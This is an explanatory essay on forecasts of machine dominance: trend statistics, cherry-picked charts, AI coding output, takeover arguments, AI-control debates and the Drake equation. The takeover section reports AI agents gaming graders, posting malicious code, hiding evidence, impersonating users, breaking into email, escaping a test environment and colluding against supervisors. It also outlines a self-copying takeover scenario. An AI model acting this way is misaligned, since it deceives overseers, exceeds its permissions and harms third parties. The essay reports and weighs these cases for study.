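real lead over the average = measured lead × V / (V + N)

If a technology seems to grow faster than average, the fraction of that difference likely to be real is V/(V + N), where V is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the real growth rates and N is the variance of the noise. If the standard deviations are 5 and 10 points, the fraction is 25/125, or one-fifth. A technology that seems to grow 20 points faster than average then probably grows only about 4 points faster. N shrinks as the record gets longer, so luck cannot explain decades of growth in computing power, but it could explain much of a steep rise that has lasted a year or two.

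Even real growth in one series may be a poor guide to technology in general. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on long-term technological forecasts, describes how the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904 to derive a "Law of Acceleration" for technological change. Coal output later fell far behind that rate. If Adams had used American whale-oil production, which by 1904 had been falling for half a century, he would have derived a law of decline instead.

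### Stalled technologies and convenient dates

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it can take each second. The clock speed of Intel's chips rose from 5 million in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate it would have reached about 620 billion by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year ran at 6.2 billion because faster chips produced too much heat. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so forecasters who might once have shown either trend now show transistor counts.

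Careful researchers also leave out stalled technologies, but they say so, as Farmer and Lafond did. Forecasters writing for the public rarely say how many data series they looked at and rejected.

The first and last years of a series also affect the forecast, especially when growth comes in bursts. Robot installations rose 11% in 2025, but they grew by less than 3% a year from their previous peak in 2022, and between 2022 and 2024 they fell slightly.

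### Lines of code and finished software

The same change can look huge or negligible depending on what a researcher counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared how their work changed. One measure was the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents they could direct step by step, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

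The effect shrank at each later stage of production. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases, the finished versions that developers make available. Quartz (2026), covering the same study, gives the largest figure for lines of code and a somewhat smaller one for releases.

| Measure | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% |
| Commits | +180% |
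| Projects | +50% |
| Releases | +20% to +30% |
| Total use of apps | No increase |

The last row covers four app marketplaces as a whole, which gained a moderate number of new apps. This is weak evidence about the quality of the software, because people have limited time each day to use apps.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equally important, that elasticity gives:

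output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the formula shows how a large gain in one part of a job can produce a small gain in the whole. It also suggests that releases could jump if machines took over the checking, so the 30% is not a limit on what AI can do.

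The right measure depends on the claim. Counting commits helps test the claim that machines will write most code, and counting releases helps test the claim that the world will get much more software. Neither count would show whether people or machines decide what software gets written, and machines would dominate only if they made those decisions.

### One cause counted several times

Forecasters often support a claim with many charts. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known example. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted a "singularity", a profound transformation of human abilities by technology, for 2045. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the claim that progress accelerates across many technologies, from electronic to biological.

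But cheaper computing helps to drive many of these trends, including faster supercomputers, better speech recognition and cheaper analysis of genes. If it stalled, several curves would flatten together. Statisticians can estimate how much independent support such charts provide:

effective number of series = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of charts and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated series to 1 for identical ones. Ten charts with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent charts, and ten with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8. The shared acceleration of METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index is another example of this correlation.

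### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's most famous chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, covers milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It shows how long ago each one happened and how much time passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold change. The points lie close to a straight line, and the intervals shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil explains this by arguing that each ability that evolves is used to create the next, so each stage comes faster than the last, and that technology continues the process.

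The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of milestones. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes his remark that the ancestors of cows passed through similar divisions. A list of milestones leading to cows could run from mammals to ruminants to cattle at shorter and shorter intervals, yet nobody expects cows to reach a singularity. The chart also groups events unevenly, treating the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone but the computer and the personal computer as two.

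In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) answered critics who said he had plotted only the points that fit. He had used fourteen lists from other people, most of whom were not discussing acceleration. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. Some dates differed between the lists, but the combined points still formed a straight line.

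This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked the points himself, but it is less convincing as evidence of independent support. The lists came from two articles by the physicist Theodore Modis, who explained in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) how weak some of them were. One consisted of his own guesses. Another came without dates from the biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, and Modis added the dates. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's online class assignment. Most lists covered only the author's own specialty, which gave some periods more weight than others. Kurzweil also counted a fifteenth list, Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

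Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates, and the spacing of its milestones partly reflects the calendar format. The Cosmic Calendar compresses 15 billion years into one year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. From 570 million to 210 million years ago, Sagan's milestones come exactly 40 million years apart, or about one a day. From the first dynasties of Sumer onward, they come 400 to 500 years apart, or about one a second. There is no acceleration within either stretch, and the intervals became shorter when Sagan switched to a smaller unit.

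Other list makers may have done something similar without a calendar. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that anyone who spaces events evenly on a logarithmic timeline will get Kurzweil's line. Suppose four events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The waits between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, and each wait is half the time from the earlier event to the present. These points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, whatever the events were. Collecting more lists does not help if the list makers share this habit, because averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias.

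Such a list also makes history appear to converge around its author's own time. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Printing with movable type had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus sailed 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would total 96 years, and history would converge in 1540. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the first 75 years of AI, Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to exponentially longer periods the further back they go, so that important events would always seem to be speeding up.

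Progress may still have accelerated. World population and energy use have grown much faster in the past two centuries than in earlier ones, which we can see without choosing milestones. But the milestone chart adds little to this evidence.

The chart's last date matters too. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. He extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that he had meant only to show past acceleration. If so, the chart is not a forecast, and the case for 2045 must rest on his other trends.

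Modis tried to forecast from the milestones. He assumed that all were equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the wait for the next one, so a shorter wait means more added complexity. He fitted an exponential and an S-curve to 28 milestones, the last of which he dated to the 1990s, and calculated when the next five should arrive.

| Future milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
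|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that none of the five had appeared, and took this as support for the S-curve. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone as important as the internet. That was 14 years after the exponential's first predicted milestone and 10 years before the S-curve's. He had also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which is hardly an independent source because it was trained on the same literature that the other lists drew on.

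Testing a forecast on later years is a good idea, but the result depended on what Modis counted as a milestone. A more generous list could have included the smartphone, gene editing and the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks, and the exponential would have looked much better. A measured quantity, such as computing power per dollar, leaves less room for judgment. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's extrapolation implied that $1,000 would buy about 10 quadrillion operations a second in 2023. Computing did keep getting cheaper, as he predicted, but even by his own data the actual figure was about a hundredth of that.

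### Two lists from 2026

All the facts in this table come from 2026.

| Pointing toward machine dominance | Pointing away from it |
|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. | None of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. |
| The best AI agent succeeded on 41% of freelance projects, up from 2.5% thirteen months earlier. | The same agent failed on nearly three projects in five. |
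| A humanoid robot sorted car parts with 96% success. | No language model could get laundry into a washing machine in a simulation. |
| AI tools raised programmers' commits by up to 180%. | Their software releases rose by 30% at most. |

A reader who saw only one column would get a strong impression, yet in two of the rows a single study or test supports opposite impressions. Readers need to know how the writer chose the facts before they can use them to judge how fast machines are advancing.

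Suppose companies and researchers publish 1,000 results about AI in a year, of which 100 are successes if progress is slow and 500 if it is fast. A writer looking for four successes will find them either way, so the list doesn't help distinguish slow progress from fast. If the writer instead picked four results at random, the chance that all four were successes would be 1 in 10,000 with slow progress and 1 in 16 with fast progress. The same four successes would then favor fast progress by a factor of 625.

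Skeptics who list only failures make the same mistake. Under either assumption there are at least 500 failures to choose from, so a list of four is evidence only if the writer chose them fairly. Four random failures would favor slow progress by a factor of only about 10.

One proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough to show that a person working with a machine can produce one, however the writer found the example and even if a thousand other attempts had failed. But the number of failures matters when the claim is about how often machines succeed or what success costs. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten mathematical problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on the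 newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If each failure also cost $2,000, the cost per solution, including failures, would be at least $40,000 at a 5% success rate and $200,000 at 1%. That is still cheap for a problem on which mathematicians had made no progress in ten years, but it is at least 20 times the announced cost.

### Fixing the list in advance

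The simplest remedy is to choose the list and the measure before seeing the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* does this with a set of open problems. A computer program can check proposed solutions, and the number of problems is public. The comment on Understanding AI put the score at 3 out of 50 and noted that the solved problems were among the less interesting. This result is less dramatic than ten solved problems, but it is easier to interpret because readers know how many problems were on the list.

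A forecaster can choose cases by a rule even after the results are known. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The ranking also made it possible to test the common belief that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

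An older list gives a similar normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, checked them again in 2020, and found that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of any group remain open after a century. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.7 of 100 open problems in a year, or one every year and a half. The lists differ, and AI Impacts warns that people may remember some kinds of conjecture better than others. Still, two lists chosen by separate rules both give a normal pace of less than one a year, so cherry-picking within mathematics cannot explain 32 in six months.

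Another limit of the count is that frequently mentioned problems tend to be old, famous and precisely stated, which may make them more attractive to AI companies than the vaguer questions many mathematicians work on. Djbinder also made the count after a wave of AI successes had drawn attention to mathematics. A selection rule can prevent cherry-picking within a field, but someone can still choose a field where AI is doing well, and a similar count of household chores would have looked very different.

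Researchers could avoid that problem by sampling from a broad catalogue of tasks, such as the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which describes more than 18,000 work tasks, from reading X-rays to repairing roofs. They could draw 100 at random, publish the list and check each year how many of the tasks machines do without human help. If machines did 20 of them, the share for all the tasks would probably lie between 12% and 28%. That margin is wide, but the sample would include tasks on which machines had made no progress, and researchers would have to keep reporting on them. They could also compare each year's result with a forecast made from earlier years. This would expose trends that were only noise, because even the steepest of 20 such trends should show no growth in new data.

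Forecasters should also let someone else grade their predictions. Kurzweil assessed 108 predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, most of them for 2009. He marked 89 as entirely correct, 13 as essentially correct and one as simply wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found the predictions difficult to score and the results open to dispute. Scoring rules written in 1999 would have settled many of those disputes.

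## Would more capable machines take control from people?

The fourth step of the argument is that more capable machines will gain control. Benchmarks, robot counts and output figures cannot test this step, because they could be the same whether or not people still controlled the machines. People who expect machines to take control describe three ways it could happen. Competition could push people into handing over decisions, machines with goals of their own could seize power, or people could give up control because they think machines would use it better. Each account has its own premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

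### Competition between firms and states

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, bases his argument on natural selection. Selection works on any population whose members differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates because of those traits. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that customers don't want. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that companies will have to rely more and more on AI to stay competitive, and that the most successful systems will be able to deceive people and seek power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, adds that competition also leads organizations to reduce human oversight, perhaps until they can no longer restore it.

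How fast this happens depends on how much better machines are at making decisions. Suppose firms run by AI start with 1% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while firms run by people grow by 5%. The ratio of AI-run to human-run business rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, so the AI-run firms need about 99 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 50% a year, they need about 13. Managers copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift. A government could stop it with taxes or fines that cancel the advantage.

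In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose influence even if no machine were hostile and machine abilities never improved suddenly. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems depend on them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials cannot ignore them all for long. If machines generated the revenue and did the fighting and administration, the government would lose that reason to listen, and citizens might struggle to defend even their right to vote.

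Oil states offer a rough test of whether governments keep serving citizens whose money they don't need, because they can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and questioned whether oil was the cause. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. So a government that no longer needs its citizens' money may keep serving them if its institutions are strong, though even Norway still needs its citizens to work.

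The competition argument assumes that machines make decisions better or more cheaply than people, that organizations using them outcompete the rest, and that no law or treaty stops them from competing this way. It also assumes that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Even then, power might end up with the few people who own the machines. Machines would dominate only if the owners also had to follow their machines' decisions to keep up with one another.

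*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is doubtful, because people who are losing their jobs and political influence may strike, riot or vote for a ban while they still can.

### Takeover by machines with other goals

Machines could take over even if everyone wanted to keep control. The argument assumes that developers will build machines much more capable than people, that these machines will pursue goals over long periods, and that some of the goals will differ from what the developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and if nobody can switch the machine off. A sufficiently capable machine would therefore have a reason to seek power, whatever its ultimate goal. The argument also assumes that people would fail to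 stop such a machine.

The case for expecting AI to have the wrong goals rests on how developers train it. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In Toronto in November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that training rewards a model for a high score, which is not always the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

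Christiano's example came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the software's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of its actions and set up a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

In July 2026 the public learned of a larger incident at OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to an assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

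Both incidents support the premise that machines sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers forbid, including deception and unauthorized access. They are weaker evidence that machines seek lasting power, because in both cases the agents were trying to finish a task people had given them.

In his first Toronto lecture, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a single person trying to stop the US military. He saw a high risk of this within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

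A week later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He also gave about a one-in-three chance that the current pace would lead within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that at full speed a superintelligence built within the year would have well over a 30% chance of taking control by the end of it. His estimate thus depends heavily on his doubts that people could control a superintelligence. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of doing so.

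Christiano is well placed to judge, as a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and a new member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. But his figures are judgments, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and that he admits few people share this view.

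In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) outlines the scenario Christiano has in mind. A group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the computers that run the internet and overthrow the US government. The machines would still need people to repair the power stations, and could pay or threaten them to do it. People could resist by refusing, but only if enough of them refused together and soon enough.

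### Handing over control willingly

In late November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems if it can do so safely. They reason that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at curing disease or preventing disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

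Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that "in life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

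Executives at rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies how to preserve individual rights and agency, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines.

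Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He called handing governance to AI a terrible idea, but took a mixed view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that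 Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The executives mostly agree on the main question. Altman, too, has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). But they all sell machines that take over more and more tasks, so they still have to decide which tasks amount to governing. Setting a hospital's budget, for example, also determines who gets treated.

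The comparison with self-driving cars supports only a partial handover of control. A city that lets cars drive themselves still sets the speed limits, and it can ban the cars if they start killing people. Accident statistics can also mostly settle whether machines should drive, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. People disagree about taxes and wars partly because they want different things, and a more accurate machine would not resolve that. Anyone arguing that people will willingly hand over control must therefore assume that machines make better decisions, that what is true of driving is also true of governing, and that people will give up the means to take power back.

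People could also give up those means without deciding to. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in July 2025 Altman described a society that relies on AI it cannot understand and drifts in a strange direction without malice from anyone. The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. In that case, each handover might be sensible on its own, and people might notice how much they had given up only when they tried to change something.

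### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect machine ability to keep growing but think people can prevent it from turning into power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can and should keep it a tool under their control. They would limit what any machine can do, whatever its goals, while those who fear a takeover usually concentrate on giving powerful machines the right goals. A company can give a program access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs, like those that halt stock trading after a sudden fall. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will spend more and more of their work supervising machines and specifying their tasks.

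They also expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious about one newer tool, which was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in finding patients whom doctors have missed.

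Electricity didn't raise productivity much until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Radiology has changed slowly too. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect magazine.

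Narayanan and Kapoor answer the competition argument with examples from other industries. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies cut corners on safety because other people suffered the harm, until regulation made the companies pay for it. Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving cars, has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which were more aggressive. But their analysis excludes military AI, where the competition argument is strongest because no regulator can fine a great power for trusting AI too much.

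They also reply that AI is not more intelligent than people who are using AI, so people using AI should be able to control any other machine. They concede that this fails in chess, where a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few important tasks are like chess. Much of the dispute depends on whether they are right. If running a company or a war became like chess, the person would only approve the machine's decisions. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that requiring human approval for every decision tends to make approval a formality. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI.

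The incidents of 2026 also count against the claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that controlling AI without giving it the right goals doesn't seem particularly hard. OpenAI is one of the world's most experienced AI developers, yet its agents got out of a test environment unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that industries learn to build better safeguards from accidents like this, as airlines did, but that works only as long as people survive the accidents and stay in charge afterwards.

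Slow adoption is a better argument against predictions of a takeover in the next few years than against eventual dominance. A quarter of American businesses already use AI. Even if institutions took 40 years to reorganize around it, as factories did with electricity, that delay would matter little to a forecast without a deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they do not know what will come after the world they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing on whether it is true.

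### The proposed ban on superintelligence

People could also forbid the most capable machines. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to do this in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

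The first definition is so broad that a court might find it covers systems people use every day, since models already outscore experts on tests of scientific knowledge and solve famous mathematical problems. The second is closer to the danger, but regulators would have to detect the ability before a machine used it.

The bill has not become law, and when Sanders announced it, Axios reported that its support was unclear. In March he had also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt data center construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed a data center in their own community. But many people object to data centers because of electricity bills and may not care about superintelligence.

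The competition argument suggests that a country that bans superintelligence will fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano also worries that if American companies slow down for safety, a foreign government could steal their models or methods and race ahead. The bill tries to deal with this by making an international ban the aim of US policy and by using export controls. International bans have sometimes worked. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, although nine have them. That record might not be good enough for AI, since Christiano's scenario requires only one company to lose control.

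### Do people rule because they are intelligent?

Warwick argued that people rule the Earth because they are the most intelligent animals, so machines that surpass them in intelligence will rule instead. Hinton similarly said in Toronto that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

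Intelligence clearly matters, since no other animal has developed comparable technology, but it cannot explain when people came to dominate. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it was rare. There were probably fewer than 10 million people when farming began, a little over 10,000 years ago. There are now more than 8 billion, and people and their livestock make up about 96% of the weight of all mammals. Over those 10,000 years, people accumulated knowledge, shared it among greater numbers and worked together in larger groups, but their brains did not grow.

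Numbers and cooperation are not enough to give a species control either, since ants have both and do not control the Earth. People seem to have an unusual ability to learn from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to apes and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others. This suggests that skill at solving puzzles did not by itself put people in charge. The finding doesn't refute Warwick, because learning from others is also a form of intelligence.

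Among people, intelligence is only weakly linked to power. Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.27, so differences in intelligence account for about 7% of the differences in leadership. Leaders also have to want power and persuade others to follow them. People inherited the desire for power from ancestors who competed for food, mates and status. Inherited drives can even put the less intelligent party in control, as when a crying baby gets its mother out of bed, an example Hinton himself has used.

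Machines already have several of these advantages. They learn from humanity's written knowledge, and a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. They can also cooperate. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that the OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages. One read "We should obey collective", and another described an agent's sacrifice of its own interests as rational.

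Machines could come to seek power even though they have no ancestors that competed for territory. They could learn to do so from human writing, or work out that power would help with some other goal. Competition between companies could also select for power-seeking, as Hendrycks argues. Developers are selecting for obedience, as dog breeders did, but so far they have had much less time and less success.

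The comparison with chimpanzees is weak because machines depend on people to design them, test them before release and supply their power. The first people did not depend on chimpanzees in any of these ways. Human history supports the worry that a large, well-coordinated population with more knowledge than ours would be hard to control, but it gives little support to Warwick's stronger claim that greater intelligence is enough to rule.

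### Signs that control has passed to machines

Machines can take over work without taking control, so a test of control has to look at cases where people and machines disagree. Suppose AI makes every loan decision at two banks. At the first, staff overturn 300 refusals out of 10,000 decisions, and those customers get their loans. At the second, staff overturn none. They may agree with every decision, or they may no longer understand the system well enough to object. The figures alone cannot show whether the second bank has lost control.

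The second bank could find out by picking 100 decisions at random each year, having staff make them without the AI, and ordering the system to carry out the staff's choices. It would record how often the system did so and how long it took. Governments could do the same with power grids, tax offices and armies. If such orders failed more and more often, control would be passing to machines, even if output kept rising and no machine had rebelled.

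A few failures would not amount to dominance, because people might still be able to shut the system down or replace it. Dominance would be clear if, as in Christiano's definition, people with the legal authority to stop the machines gave the order and used every means they had to enforce it, but the machines carried on. By then it would be too late to act on the evidence, which is a good reason to run the drills early.

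## Why do some astronomers expect intelligence elsewhere to be mostly machine?

The fifth step of the argument for machine dominance extends the forecast for Earth to other planets. Several astronomers, along with a few historians and philosophers who work with them, think most intelligence in the universe is probably already artificial. Nobody has found intelligence beyond Earth, so their case depends on how long civilizations last and for how much of that time living beings remain the leading intelligence.

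### The Drake equation

In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of civilizations in the galaxy that astronomers could detect now:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R* | Suitable stars that form in the galaxy each year |
| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets |
| ne | Planets in each such system with conditions suitable for life |
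| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears |
| fi | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence emerges |
| fc | Fraction of planets with intelligence that develop detectable technology |
| L | Average time for which a technological civilization lasts, in years |

The meaning of L depends on what N counts. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) points out that if N is the number of civilizations that use radio, L is how long they use radio, not how long they exist.

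Astronomers know the first three factors fairly well, thanks largely to the Kepler space telescope, which found thousands of planets around other stars. They know very little about the rest. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) describes fi as the least constrained of the biological factors, partly because nobody has a method for detecting or measuring intelligence in matter or signals.

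Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, puts the product of the first three factors at about 0.1 a year and uses an optimistic 0.1 for the next three combined. A new civilization then arises every 100 years on average, so N, the number existing at any time, is 0.01 × L, where L is their average lifetime in years. That gives ten civilizations if they last 1,000 years and 10,000 if they last a million. Biologists tend to suggest values much smaller than the optimistic 0.1, which would make civilizations proportionally rarer.

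The first six factors together give the rate at which civilizations arise, so N is that rate multiplied by their average lifetime. This holds in a steady state, when civilizations arise as often as they end. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* (2018) gives the example of 10,000 civilizations that each last 5,000 years, in which case two must end and two must arise every year. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (Kipping, 2021) treats N as an average around which the real number fluctuates by chance.

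### Dick's three premises

Dick made the fullest case for a postbiological universe in 2003, starting from three premises. The oldest civilizations could be billions of years old. Technological civilizations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer. In the long run, culture changes a civilization faster than biology does.

For the first premise, he worked forward from the Big Bang, 13.7 billion years ago. Sun-like stars with rocky planets could have begun forming about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, about as long as it took on Earth, it could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and four to five billion years ago in our galaxy. Other astronomers' estimates ranged from 1.7 billion to 8 billion years.

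But we can infer little about the age of a typical civilization from the age of the oldest one. If every civilization faces the same risk of collapse each year, as Kipping assumes, the average age of civilizations existing at any moment equals the average lifetime of a civilization. With an average lifetime of 10,000 years, a typical civilization would be about 10,000 years old, even if the first one arose five billion years ago. The second premise therefore matters much more than the first.

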